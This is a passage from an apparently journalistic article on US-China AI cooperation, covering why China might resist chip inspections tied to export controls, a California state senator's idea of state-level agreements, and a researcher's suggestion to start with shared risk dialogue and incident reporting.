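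Export controls give China a more specific reason to resist inspection. Washington would learn from an accurate count of China's AI chips how well its controls were working and where the smuggled chips had gone, which would help it design the next round of restrictions. China would probably ask for a promise that nobody could use inspection data to enforce export controls, and American officials would find such a promise hard to make because Congress wants more tracking of chips. An inspection firm could help by reporting national totals without serial numbers or addresses, but less detailed reports would make cheating easier.

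Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might be slow in Washington and that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others could adopt. California is home to several leading AI companies and could require them to report incidents. But the US Constitution restricts the agreements that a US state can make with a foreign government, and no US state can promise access to military computers or lift federal export controls.

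The national dialogue could take a similarly small first step. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term aim was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. This is much less demanding than inspecting a chip factory, but officials would have to practise some of the same skills. They would need to agree on what an incident is, decide who must report it and protect the information they receive. Officials who can't agree on when to contact each other are unlikely to agree on factory inspections.
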